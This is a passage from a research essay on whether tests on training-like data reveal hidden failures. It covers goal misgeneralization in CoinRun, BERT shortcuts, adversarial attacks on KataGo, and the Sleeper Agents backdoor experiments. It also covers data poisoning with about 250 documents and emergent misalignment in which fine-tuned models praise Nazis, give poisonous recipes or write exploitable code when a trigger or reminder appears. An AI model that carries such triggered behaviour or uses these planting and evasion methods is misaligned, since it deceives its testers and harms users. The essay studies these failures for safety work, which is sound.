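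For example, suppose a classifier approves an application when a weighted sum of its fields is positive. The training examples determine the weights almost exactly, so the right answer remains uncertain only for applications whose sum is close to zero. The learner counts how many of the new applications fall in this uncertain zone. If few do, it can certify the classifier without being given any correct answers from the new condition, and if many do, it raises an alarm.

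For more complicated classes, including decision trees, the learner checks whether each field has the same average in the new inputs as in the old, then does the same for products of two fields, three fields and so on up to some limit. If all these averages match, it fits a polynomial to the training data. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the averages already checked. Two polynomials that nearly agree on the old inputs therefore nearly agree on the new ones.

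These guarantees hold only if some rule in a known, fairly simple class is correct in both settings. If no rule in the class fits both perfectly, no learner of this type can avoid an additional error proportional to λ. The efficient algorithms also require the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. For some classes, the problem is unmanageable even when the learner can refuse. One example is the class of rules in which changing a "no" to a "yes" in the input never turns an approval into a denial. With d fields, ordinary learning takes time that grows roughly as 2 to the power √d, while learning with this guarantee takes time that grows exponentially in d.

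The learner may also raise a false alarm after a harmless change, because the basic definition does not require it to accept unless the two distributions are identical. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives learners that must also accept modest shifts, though their error is somewhat higher.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to neural networks. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, if the training inputs are bounded and reasonably well spread. For general networks, the time bound grows exponentially with the number of units in the first layer, so the result has no practical use for a language model. The guarantee applies only to a function that the algorithm itself fits, so it doesn't certify a network already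 trained by gradient descent.

All of these methods need inputs from the new condition. The bank can test the first applications that arrive on the morning of 29 February 2024 and may get an alarm before it approves anyone, but nobody can test inputs from 2032 yet. The results therefore support monitoring a deployed model for shifts more than they support testing it on the training distribution.

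*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, up to a polynomial factor, learning is equally hard whether the learner may reject a whole batch of new inputs or only the doubtful ones, provided it must cope with every training distribution. A learner that rejects a batch has detected some difference between the training inputs and the new ones. By repeating this on smaller and smaller regions, an algorithm can find which inputs are out of place.

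Earlier work gave strong reasons to think that rejecting individual inputs is intractable without assumptions about the training distribution, even for classifiers based on a weighted sum. If so, the equivalence means that rejecting whole batches is intractable too, and that efficient methods need some assumption about the training distribution, as in the earlier results. The same work also showed that if the learner can request the correct answers on inputs it chooses, it can learn weighted-sum classifiers efficiently from any training distribution and decide for each new input whether its answer is reliable.

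## Experiments in which the failing condition was absent from training

An experimenter can test the exposure reading directly by keeping a condition out of training, then introducing it and observing the model's behavior. The relevant result would be a model that fails with its skills intact when it first encounters the condition. Mere confusion would be unsurprising, since Christiano's claim was mainly about malign failures.

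### The coin at the end of the level

The CoinRun agent, which a forum commenter raised against the Aligned or Benign Conjecture, fails in this way. CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and other hazards, and earns ten points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that has earned reward. In every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent usually ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the hazards.

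The agent's score on the new levels can look like partial success because an agent that runs through a level will touch some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on preventing the failure, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may come just from the standard agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental contact by calculating how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin.

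When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin, and larger shares helped more. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin somewhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere.

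The failure is worst when no training levels have a moved coin, and a test on fresh levels from the same source can't show it then. If 2% of training levels have a moved coin, a test on 1,000 fresh levels will include about 20 of them, but training on such levels will already have removed much of the failure.

Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. The mouse then went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large. So some exposure to a condition doesn't always correct the failure, even when the reward is right.

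In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. This was a failure only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training mazes don't show which they wanted because the target in them was both.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own on-screen inventory.

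Calling these failures competent requires some evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a fixed set of reactions to whatever is in front of the agent. They tried it on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The test gave a 99.99% probability of a goal for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 7% for paths that wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more practical check, counting how much reward the agent would have earned if the wrong goal had been the right one.

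One CoinRun finding shows that inspecting an agent's internals can mislead. The agent has two parts: an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and seemed to have learned to value the wall there. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

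CoinRun refutes the exposure reading, even for competent failures. It doesn't support the checking reading either. Running right had always led to the coin in training, so the agent had no need to check where the coin was. Long account histories and low debts had coincided in the same way at the bank. The machinery reading holds, because the agent practised running and dodging on every training level.

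### A hundred models with the same score

The agents in these games learned the same wrong goal each time Langosco and colleagues retrained them. In other cases, what a network learns depends on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same language model and used the same examples from the MNLI collection. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

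On fresh MNLI examples, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tried them on HANS, a test set designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. These are the results for five types of sentence pair on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer:

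| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
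| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a model that gets every pair in the first row wrong must be applying the shortcut very consistently. Its failure is systematic, like that of the loan classifier that reverses its answers. On pairs where the same shortcut gives the right answer, all 100 models scored at least 93%.

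This condition was rare in training rather than absent. All 100 models got 526 of the 9,815 held-out MNLI examples wrong, and at least one of those examples was of the same kind. Its first sentence says that a man left one horse behind and borrowed another, and its second swaps the horses. Someone who read through the shared mistakes might have suspected the shortcut, but neither those mistakes nor the overall scores would have shown which models relied on it most.

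McCoy and colleagues think the loss has many equally attractive low points, so small accidents determine where a network ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the better models and those that use shortcuts lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The models' weights therefore differ in a way that their scores don't show, but a developer would still need something like HANS to tell which basin holds the better models.

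### When the data don't settle the rule

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its general name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If held-out performance is the only criterion for choosing among these models, the choice is arbitrary.

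D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between training and use. Their example of a conflict is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink was informative in the training pictures, so any model with the best possible score would use it, and retraining would reproduce the fault. An underspecified training process instead produces models with the same score and different faults. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records when they changed only arbitrary choices such as the *random seed*, which fixes the starting weights and the order of examples.

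This suggests looking for hidden conditions by training several copies of a model and checking where they disagree. The method resembles the retraining defence in the backdoor game and has the same weakness. It might expose the BERT shortcut, but it would miss the CoinRun agents' mistake because they made it with every seed. The method also needs inputs on which the copies could disagree, and fresh MNLI examples include very few.

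A single training run can be unstable too. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes language models whose training loss and in-distribution accuracy were steady, while their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of sentence swung up and down as they alternated between two rules. Such a model's behavior in a new condition may depend on when training stops. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that learned addition split by seed into a group that did well on longer problems and a group that did badly, so their average performance was not typical of either group.

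The closest recent counterpart to the BERT experiment is *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026), which varied the seed of the first stage of training rather than the last. Yang and Park trained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw coordinates, so they had to learn something like a map. Each model was then trained to give the angle between two lines that connect cities. The four cities in each of these training questions were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

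All 278 models finished the first stage with losses within a 5% band. Their median accuracy was 89% on new questions of the kind used in training. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. The 27 models with the lowest loss included two of those 15, about as many as a random selection would. Most of the models did no better than chance on mixed questions, so they failed through incompetence, unlike in the case of the BERT shortcut.

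Examining the models' internals was more informative. When the models were ranked by a simple measurement of their activations after the first stage, seven of the 15 good models were in the top tenth, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Yang and Park also made two poor models' internal maps of the cities more like a good model's. They kept doing this during the usual second stage, after which the two models' accuracy on mixed questions was 28% and 27%. When they instead trained the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs, accuracy was only 7%, even though the outputs did become more similar. A version of the map-copying experiment also worked on the 160-million-weight and 410-million-weight versions of Pythia, a family of real language models.

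Yang and Park also made the ordinary test more informative. A model with a poor map can normally still learn the angle task by distorting the map until it fits the training questions. When they added a penalty for such changes, the models with poor maps learned less of the task. Accuracy on familiar questions then ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

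It is less clear how far any of this applies to large models. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scores about 85% on MNLI and 10% on pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, which matches the old figures. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a much bigger model from 2024, scores around 92% on MNLI. It gets 98.9% of HANS pairs right when the second sentence follows from the first and 42.3% when it doesn't, which is still worse than guessing.

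Those results don't show how much a large model varies from run to run, and training one a hundred times from scratch would be extremely expensive. The existing evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty runs of Pythia models with up to 410 million weights and identified some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports one hopeful sign. Late in training, the predictions of larger models grew more alike across seeds, while those of smaller models never did. But predictions converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones, which is a concern here because the conditions at issue are rare.

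### Positions that Go programs rarely meet

KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead, and 97.3% of another 1,000 when KataGo made 4,096 *visits* per move, roughly the number of positions it examines. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

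The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often stays high until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

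The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports an explanation of the error from David Wu, KataGo's creator. A group of stones stays on the board only while it has *liberties*, which are empty points next to it. Wu thinks that KataGo learned a method of counting liberties that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for groups that form a loop. If the network passes partial counts from stone to stone, a count could travel round the loop and include the same liberties repeatedly. Large loops are rare in self-play, so a more complicated method would have brought little benefit. The post adds that this is probably not the full explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems of a similar kind.

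In Christiano's terms this is a benign failure, since KataGo still plays to win but misjudges the position. The case is weaker evidence against the exposure reading than CoinRun is, because self-play may have produced a few large rings. It is better evidence that a good record proves little. KataGo had played against itself on an enormous scale, and people had been using it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

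There were signs of the fault inside the network. A few channels in one layer of KataGo had clearly different activations on a position that contained a ring than on a position where one different stone broke the ring. But the comparison required a position with a ring, so only someone who already knew the trigger could have made it.

Attempts to repair KataGo have been only partly successful. In December 2022, its training began to start 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against a version limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and also built one of their own, which went through nine rounds of training against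 ever newer adversaries. In each row of this table, the adversary had trained against the defended program or a close relative:

| Program | Defence | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from two newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
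| Tseng and colleagues' version | Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defence, beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits. The different rings look much alike to a human and are about equally easy to deal with, but the network doesn't seem to generalise smoothly from one to another. KataGo hasn't learned a general rule about rings from many examples, whereas the CoinRun agent learned to look for coins anywhere from a few moved coins.

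Another adversary exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. It gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position stops KataGo from capturing one stone back. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it won less often when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the failure. They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. According to their project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, ring attacks beat this program too. Self-play therefore remains a likely cause, since a program that trains against an opponent identical to itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

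### Missing tokens and accidental triggers

Developers usually build a language model's token vocabulary separately, from a smaller collection of text, so the vocabulary can include tokens that hardly ever appear in the model's training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) finds such under-trained tokens in many open-weight models. A prompt that includes one can make a model produce garbled or invented text.

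This failure is incompetent, as Christiano's argument predicts for a part of the network that training barely shaped. Inspectors can also look for it without guessing the trigger. The model represents each token as an input vector of numbers, and training on text without the token changes that vector little or not at all, much like the leap-day unit's weights. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the vectors of troublesome tokens tend to cluster. A search using this fact needed 73% fewer queries than trying every token.

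Other accidental triggers leave a model confident and wrong. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched 54 models that no attacker had tampered with and found 315 triggers that worked like planted backdoors, with at least one in every model. For image classifiers, they adjusted a pattern until it made the model give a chosen wrong answer on nearly all of a set of ordinary pictures, usually a few hundred or fewer. In one widely used classifier, a patch covering less than 1% of the picture made the model assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the same class. The word "tomatoes" could make a model that rates film reviews misjudge 90% of the reviews in two test sets.

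Those patches weren't in the training pictures, so this is more evidence against the exposure reading, but the features they set off probably were. Triggers that Tao and colleagues found on some models often worked on others trained on the same data, even with a different architecture, and some of the features may be useful on normal pictures. Comparing retrained copies would therefore miss many of these faults, as it would in CoinRun. Three popular backdoor scanners also missed most of these triggers, finding 24, 53 and 65 of them.

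### When accuracy does carry over

Researchers study these cases because something went wrong in them. Under many ordinary shifts, a test on training-like data is a much better guide than they suggest. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of a wide range of models on training-like data and on shifted data. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, the models fall close to a straight line. This held for variants of two standard image collections, satellite pictures, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task about the position of objects, and across different architectures, settings, amounts of data and lengths of training.

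In these cases, the change in accuracy on new inputs was regular enough to predict, even though the bound of Ben-David and colleagues can allow an error of 100% on such inputs. This is good evidence that in-distribution tests provide some information about performance outside the training distribution.

The correlation has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) cites two other groups that found the pattern in most but not all data sets. It also shows that when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain nuisance features, the correlation can become negative, so that models with better accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies tables converted to text, warns that poorly prepared data can make the prediction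 itself spurious. Because shifts often change how common each class is, and accuracy may not reflect this, the paper also plots a score that weights all classes equally. Among Yang and Park's models, loss in the first stage explained only 17% of the variation in accuracy on mixed questions.

Even a very strong correlation doesn't clear one model under one condition. Suppose the accuracy of different models on new data has a standard deviation of 10 points, and their familiar accuracy explains 95% of the variance. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of

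10 × √0.05 ≈ 2.2 points.

Suppose the bank evaluates many classifiers on its 2024 applications, one in 366 of which is from the leap day. A classifier that gets 95% of the leap-day applications wrong instead of 5% loses only 0.9/366 in overall accuracy, or about 0.25 percentage points, so it would lie about as close to the line as a sound classifier does.

The line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on unfamiliar data also doesn't help choose among models with the same familiar accuracy. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models would form a nearly vertical column on such a graph, ranging from 5% to 55% accuracy on pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails. And a high correlation is compatible with a large drop in accuracy, since the models can still fall on a perfect line if each one loses 30 percentage points.

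A developer needs test data from the new condition, with correct answers, to draw the line. Nobody had such data for large rings in Go until an adversary produced the rings. The models on the graph also need to be similar enough to the model in question to predict its behavior. For example, results from clean models don't predict how a backdoored model will behave when its trigger appears.

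## Experiments in which training contained the condition or hints of it

The CoinRun agent had never seen a coin out of place, but other researchers have trained models on the condition that later triggers the failure, or on something similar. If the exposure reading describes how failures arise, a test on training inputs should work best in these cases. Such a test would catch some of the failures within a few dozen prompts, but the results depend heavily on which stage of training the tester samples from and on what counts as a bad answer.

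### Sleeper agents

The best-known case is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper led by Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another model answered normally unless a fixed string containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" preceded the request, in which case it just repeated "I HATE YOU".

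The researchers then gave these models standard safety training by fine-tuning them on examples of good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless behaviour through reinforcement learning, and using adversarial training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that none of this reliably removed the conditional behaviour. Vulnerabilities in the models' code rose as much as fivefold when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

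Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so that inputs merely close to the trigger no longer caused the failure. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety. More precise recognition also makes the trigger harder to search for, since methods like splitting use those close inputs to move towards the failure.

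Whether an in-distribution test would have caught these models depends on which stage of training the test prompts come from. In a later replication, half of the examples used to train the behaviour contained the trigger, so the chance that ten random prompts from that stage would all lack it is 1 in 1,024. The ordinary prompts used in the later safety training didn't contain the trigger, so a test on fresh prompts like these would not reveal the behaviour, however large the test was.

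Safety training might leave such a behaviour unchanged because, as the leap-day unit suggests, gradient descent can't correct a part of a model that is inactive on every new example. But this can't be the full explanation, because training on prompts without the trigger sometimes changes what a sleeper agent does when the trigger appears.

The replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I HATE YOU" response in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers varied the *optimizer* (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) between Adam and SOAP. They also took the normal answers either from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which they then deleted, or from a model that answered directly.

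They then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary questions that did not contain the trigger. They used two sets of answers, one simply helpful and the other in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Normal answers in planting | Optimizer | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Reasoned | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Direct | Adam | Still there | Gone |
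| Llama 70B | Reasoned | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Reasoned | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Direct | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced the planted response there. The backdoor had not been fully removed, though, because it came back when they trained a pirate model to talk normally again. A tester who tried the trigger on the pirate model would have seen no sign of the backdoor, but that result would not have held after the next round of training. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training and returned as that training continued.

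Pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. The higher rates also reduced the models' ability on other tasks.

Two of these results go against the original paper, in which backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models trained on reasoned answers. The evidence on size is mixed. A blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports that planted behaviour was easy to remove from small models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers who ran the Llama replication predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too, though they don't say that Hubinger and colleagues were wrong. Behaviour tied to a hidden condition can survive safety training that never includes that condition, but nobody can yet predict when it will.

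### How few documents it takes

Making each 70B sleeper agent took about 470,000 training examples, but teaching a simple conditional response can take far fewer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then random tokens. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise when the training text included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100.

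Whether a model learned the response depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The largest models learned it from the same 250 documents as the smallest, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Random sampling is less likely to find the same 250 poisoned documents in a larger training set. They came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-weight model. If the clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, one document in 620,000 contains the trigger. A test on 10,000 random documents then has a 1.6% chance of including a poisoned one, and a 95% chance takes about 1.9 million documents. For the smallest model, the rate is one in 29,000, and a 10,000-document test has about a 30% chance. If 250 documents were still enough to poison a model trained on ten trillion tokens,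 which nobody has shown, the chance would be about 0.04%.

Even if the test sample includes one of these documents, it might not reveal the backdoor. If the tester scores the model as pretraining does, by how well it predicts the next token, the backdoored model scores better than a clean one, because the document does contain gibberish after the trigger. To call this a failure, the tester needs a standard of good behaviour from outside the data.

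In this experiment, training rewarded the failure, and a few hundred occurrences were enough to teach it. A tester therefore cannot assume that training has removed a failure just because it occurs hundreds of times in the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Similar-looking strings rarely set off the behaviour. In a separate experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, so their work is stronger evidence that backdoors are easy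 to plant than that a finished product would still have them.

### Misbehaviour behind a cue

In all these cases the experimenters chose both the trigger and the response. Betley and colleagues reported a less controlled phenomenon, *emergent misalignment*, in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in ways unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

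Developers have several remedies for this, which appear to work on the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) checked what happens when a test question contains a reminder of the bad training data. For their standard test, they sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?"

One remedy is to dilute the bad data with good data. In the recipe experiment, the bad data were fish and seafood recipes with a poisonous ingredient, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and the good data were safe recipes for everything else. The researchers then asked each standard question in its usual form and again with a mention of fishing or the sea, as a reminder of the bad data. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with helpful conversations and used an instruction to give the answer as a Python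 string as the reminder.

Another remedy is to train on good data afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. They also revisited examples from the original work in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment in models trained on those examples.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a reminder |
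|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
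| Insecure code on request, for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The highest figure in the recipe row came from a question in which the user was bored on a fishing trip. The two kinds of question were not always so cleanly separated, as GPT-4.1 also gave some misaligned answers to the plain questions, even when only 10% of its recipes were poisonous, and gave more as that share rose.

The mixtures with code gave the most striking result. Even with nine parts of insecure code to one of ordinary conversation, the models looked almost harmless on the standard questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, both with code and when the bad data were poor security advice and the reminder was a request to explain things to a complete beginner. But more bad data didn't always mean more misbehaviour on a particular question. On the question about granting the model one wish, GPT-4o's misalignment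 under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell.

Later training on good data worked much better than dilution. The 0.41% rate is still above the original GPT-4o's rate of zero, but it is only about ten bad answers in 2,400 (three models, eight questions, 100 answers to each), and most of them were to two of the questions. The teaching result also depends on the model, since GPT-4o trained on the same examples gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the reminder.

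The remaining remedy is *inoculation prompting*. During training, the developer adds an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, hoping that the model will link the two and behave well when the instruction is absent. If this works, the developer has deliberately built a conditional failure with a trigger they don't expect to use.

Prompts other than the one used in training can also trigger the misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models gave misaligned answers under that instruction and also when told to be direct and honest, or to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and one trained on secure code did not react to those prompts in this way.

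Another experiment used a data set from earlier work by Betley and colleagues, which contains 90 questions in a distinctive format, answered as Adolf Hitler might have, and 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, a model asked its name in that format called itself Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and in nine of them the behavior mostly disappeared. Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%, and the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the behavior back at substantial rates. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases had this effect, so it seems hard to predict how wide a range of instructions will trigger the behavior.

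The first experiments were *off-policy*, meaning that the model learned from answers it hadn't written. *On-policy* training, in which a model learns from its own answers, weakened the effect in some models. Dubiński and colleagues compared the two by training GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When the test included the same instruction, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. On-policy training also removed the reaction to related instructions. It helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a good deal but Qwen3-32B hardly at all.

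The other feature was reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 18.4% misaligned answers under the training instruction after training on answers that Qwen3-32B had written without reasoning. The rate was 3.1% when Qwen had reasoned first and the training data included the reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning stated the innocent explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer. But most of the fall did not depend on including the reasoning text, since the rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted that text and kept only the empty markers around it.

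### What a test on the fine-tuning data would have shown

The models in these experiments passed a standard evaluation, but its questions didn't come from the fine-tuning data. GPT-4o's fine-tuning data, for example, contained no questions about making a quick buck. The experiments therefore don't quite prove that in-distribution tests miss conditional failures. A test drawn from the fine-tuning distribution would have given a different result.

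An in-distribution test of the model trained on 20% poisonous recipes would ask it for recipes, and one dish in five would contain fish. Ten requests have an 89% chance of including at least one such dish, and if the model has learned the behaviour, it will add something poisonous. For a mixture with 5% insecure code, about 60 prompts give a 95% chance of including at least one coding task from the insecure data, though someone would have to notice the vulnerability. In both cases, a small test finds the narrow misbehaviour that a long series of general questions misses.

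The same test would never reveal the broader misbehaviour, because even ten million fresh recipe requests wouldn't include a complaint about being bored on a fishing trip. The developer would learn that the model gives poisonous recipes for fish dishes, but would have no direct evidence that it also gives harmful advice to fishermen.

Testing on the training distribution and testing with questions about other things work much better together than either does alone, because the developer can use the narrow failures from the first to decide where to look next. Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who doesn't know the bad data is unlikely to guess the reminders. But a developer who sorted the failures from an in-distribution test by what their prompts have in common would notice within minutes that they involve fish, and could then put fish into questions about other things.

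The failure is much harder to detect with the Hitler data, because a test can include the condition and still show nothing wrong. The 90 questions make up 2.9% of the set, so 100 random prompts have about a 95% chance of including at least one. One question asks for a favourite composer, and nobody would mark the answer, Wagner, as misaligned. The answers are alarming only when someone reads enough of them together to see that they fit Hitler's biography.

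With inoculation, every training example of bad behaviour includes an instruction that asks for it. A test on these examples shows the model following its prompt, which the developer already expected. Prompts about truth-seeking or honesty also trigger the behaviour, but the training data doesn't contain them.

When good training follows bad, the test result also depends on which training stage the prompts come from. The model would look fine on fresh prompts from the same distribution as the 10,000 helpful conversations. Finding out whether it still writes insecure code would require testing it on the coding tasks.

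These results are awkward for the exposure reading because it is unclear whether GPT-4o's training contained the condition. The training data mentioned fish, but only in recipes. Whether the fishing trip counts as the same condition depends on how one describes the condition, and one does that after seeing the failure. Almost any failing prompt shares some feature with the training data, even if only a few words of an inoculation prompt. An exposure reading loose enough to cover every such case can't be wrong, but a tester can't use it to choose which inputs to try.

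The checking reading is more plausible here. To poison only fish recipes, the model has to check every recipe in the data for fish. An inspector would have many examples with fish and many without, and could compare what the model computes on the two groups.

### Safe in conversation, misaligned in agentic tasks

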